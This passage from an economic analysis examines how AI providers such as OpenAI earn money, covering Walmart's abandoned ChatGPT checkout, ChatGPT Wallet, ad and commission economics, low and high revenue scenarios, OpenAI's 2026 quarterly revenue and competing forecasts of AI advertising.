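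Instant Checkout did not last. Walmart began offering about 200,000 products through it in November 2025 and ended the experiment by March. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that people were about a third as likely to buy in the chat as after clicking through to Walmart's website. Walmart now puts its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, and customers pay through Walmart's system. This result is weak evidence about agents, since people still had to choose the products themselves and may have trusted a familiar checkout page more.

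EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI had ended its checkout initiative and was concentrating on helping people find companies and products. Two days after that report, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a system that lets the company's personal agents, called dots, pay for things with the user's approval and without ever seeing the card number. At first, only American subscribers to the expensive Pro plan can use it.

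OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now but could add a fee later, according to Owen (2026) in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*. Sellers can also block agents. Owen mentions that Amazon does, which puts a large part of online shopping out of reach.

OpenAI currently earns far more by selling a click than it would from a commission on sales. Each visit from a ChatGPT ad brought shops an average of $0.89 in sales, so a 4% commission would be 3.6 cents. The one advertiser whose price is known paid $1.72 per click. Shops may not keep paying that much, but at 26 cents per click ChatGPT's ads would give them the same return as Google's, and OpenAI would still earn about seven times the commission.

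Agents could narrow this gap if people who use them buy more. Faisal reports that WPP Media's research found people are 4.4 times more likely to buy when an AI agent helps them. Some of that difference must come from people turning to an agent when they have already decided to buy. Even if the agent caused all of it, the average commission would rise only to about 16 cents. Commissions look more promising for travel, where bookings are large and hotels are used to paying 15%.

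### Low and high cases

The table applies the formula to each source of revenue. The budgets for advertising, software and wages come from the forecasts and estimates above. The subscription budget assumes 2 billion users paying $20 a month, and the purchase budget is a round figure for worldwide online retail sales. The percentages are assumptions.

| Source of revenue | Yearly budget | Share AI reaches (low, high) | Share providers keep (low, high) | Low case | High case |
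|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $1.3 trillion | 10%, 30% | 80%, 95% | $104 billion | $371 billion |
| Consumer subscriptions | $480 billion | 15%, 40% | 50%, 85% | $36 billion | $163 billion |
| Business software | $1.2 trillion | 20%, 60% | 25%, 50% | $60 billion | $360 billion |
| Wages | $58 trillion | 5%, 30% | 5%, 20% | $145 billion | $3,480 billion |
| Commissions on purchases | $6 trillion | 5%, 25% | 2%, 4% | $6 billion | $60 billion |

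The low case for advertising is a little below WPP's forecast for generative search in 2030. It also assumes providers keep 80% of the revenue, because Google has had to pay about 18% of its search revenue to phone and browser makers. The high case assumes AI takes over all search advertising and wins about another tenth of the market from television, social media and shops.

The low case for subscriptions is 300 million people, about as many as subscribed to Netflix at the end of 2024, paying an average of $10 a month. The high case is 800 million people paying $20 a month, with 15% going to app stores. For software, the rest of the money goes to the companies that build products on the models. The low case for wages uses the $5 price from the invoice example. The high case assumes that providers stay far enough ahead of open-weight models to charge $20 for $100 of work.

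The rows overlap, so adding their totals would count some money twice. A company might pay for AI bookkeeping with money it used to spend on a bookkeeper and accounting software. A hotel that pays commissions to an agent will probably spend less on ads.

The high case for advertising is less than four times the low case, while for wages it is 24 times. Advertising is an old market with well-known prices, so its ceiling is fairly easy to estimate. The ceiling on wages depends on how much work AI can do and how strongly providers compete, both of which are unknown.

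Whether direct sales could bring in more than advertising depends on how much of the world's work AI does and how much providers can charge for it. If AI does 5% of the work at 5% of the price, direct sales bring in less than advertising does in its high case. At that price, AI would have to do about 13% of all work for direct sales to bring in more. If providers could charge 20% of the price, a little over 3% of all work would be enough.

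### Where OpenAI's revenue comes from

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly triple that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the annualized run rate at about $50 billion. That rate is more than four times the quarter's revenue because sales were growing quickly.

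In September, Axios reported that OpenAI's run rate was almost $70 billion. According to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that figure was an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting, which counts sales through cloud partners in full. Comparing OpenAI's lower figure of $50 billion with Anthropic's $80 billion therefore makes OpenAI look smaller than it is.

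Friar said that businesses and consumers now each provide half of OpenAI's revenue. A few days earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said businesses provided over half, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. Rounding could explain the difference.

Friar also said that business revenue doubled from the second quarter to the third and that consumer revenue grew by 20%. Total revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion. If the total reached $10 billion in the third, business revenue would have risen from about $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion, and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5.1 billion. The business share of revenue would have risen from about 37% to 49%. This is hard to reconcile with Blake's report that business and consumer revenue were already about equal early in the year.

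杨 also reports that OpenAI has more than 100 million subscribers. If ads brought in around $200 million of its consumer revenue that quarter, subscribers paid an average of about $16 a month. That is between the prices of Go ($8) and Plus ($20), so Go has not replaced the more expensive plans.

Ads are still a small part of the company's revenue. Their run rate before the holidays was $2 billion, or 4% of $50 billion. Even the $3 billion rate after Cyber Monday, which EconoTimes reported, would be 6%. In the third quarter, before most of the recent growth in ads, the share was closer to 2%.

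At their latest rates, OpenAI's sales to business customers and Anthropic's revenue together come to about $105 billion a year, already about half the combined low cases for software and wages. WPP estimates that all generative search advertising will bring in about $9.8 billion in 2026, less than a tenth of the low case for ads. Advertising may have more room to grow, or its low case may be too high.

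### Forecasts of ad revenue and results so far

Forecasts of AI advertising revenue differ widely, partly because they cover different things. Barclays's and OpenAI's forecasts cover only ChatGPT. Emarketer's covers all standalone chatbots, but only in the United States. WPP's is global and includes ads around AI answers from Google and the Chinese search company Baidu.

| Forecast | What it covers | 2026 | 2030 |
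|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to investors | ChatGPT, worldwide | $2.5 billion | – |
| Barclays, April 2026 | ChatGPT, worldwide | $2.4 billion | $102 billion |
| Emarketer, June 2026 | Standalone chatbots, United States | Less than $1 billion | Just over $5 billion |
| WPP Media, June 2026 | Generative search, worldwide | $5.1 billion | More than $100 billion |
| WPP Media, December 2026 | Generative search, worldwide | $9.8 billion | More than $120 billion |

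PPC Land also quotes Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott, who says OpenAI expects about $50 billion in American ad revenue in 2030. Elliott thinks the entire market ChatGPT is competing for will be a tenth of that.

ChatGPT's ads will probably bring in roughly $800 million this year, which is about a third of what OpenAI and Barclays expected but consistent with Emarketer's forecast. OpenAI opened the ads to small businesses and most countries only partway through the year, which makes the shortfall less serious.

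Between June and December, WPP nearly doubled its estimate of 2026 spending on AI search ads, but this may not mean more revenue for ChatGPT, because the American estimate hardly changed. In June the United States accounted for 60% of the $5.1 billion total, according to Digiday, or about $3.1 billion. In December WPP put American spending at $3 billion and Chinese spending at $5.1 billion, as 凤凰网 reports. The increase came from other countries, where WPP may simply have found better data or started to count more products. AdExchanger's *Ad revenue stands to grow by 8.9% this year* (2026) reports a warning from the forecast's lead author, Kate Scott-Dawkins, that a new channel has no past data to guide predictions.

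Emarketer's figure is low because it thinks that a chatbot has room for fewer ads than a page of search results, that most people will use AI through Google rather than a separate chatbot, and that ChatGPT's price per thousand ad showings will fall to about $15 by 2030. At that price, the $102 billion that Barclays forecasts would require 6.8 trillion ad showings a year. People send ChatGPT a little over 900 billion messages a year at the last published rate, so ChatGPT would have to show an average of more than seven ads per answer, counting answers to subscribers who see no ads.

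Barclays could still be right if both use and prices rise a lot. With three times as many messages and one ad beside every answer, advertisers would have to pay about $37 per thousand ads, which is more than they seem to pay now. With 2 billion users, ChatGPT would earn $51 from each of them a year, half of what Google earns from search. That is possible for a service people use to plan their shopping, but the total would be most of the $120 billion that WPP expects for the whole category, and Google is unlikely to leave ChatGPT that large a share.

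Emarketer's forecast of $5 billion by 2030 looks too low. If half of ChatGPT's $2 billion run rate comes from the United States, American advertisers are already spending $1 billion a year, only nine months after the first ads. Reaching $5 billion would take growth of about 50% a year, while ChatGPT's ad revenue grew tenfold between March and August. Growth that fast won't last, but it would have to slow very abruptly for Emarketer to be right.

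OpenAI's own forecast of $11 billion from ads in 2027 can be tested sooner. If annualized ad revenue starts the year at $2 billion and rises by the same amount each month, it has to reach about $11 billion by the end of June and $20 billion by the end of December to meet the forecast.
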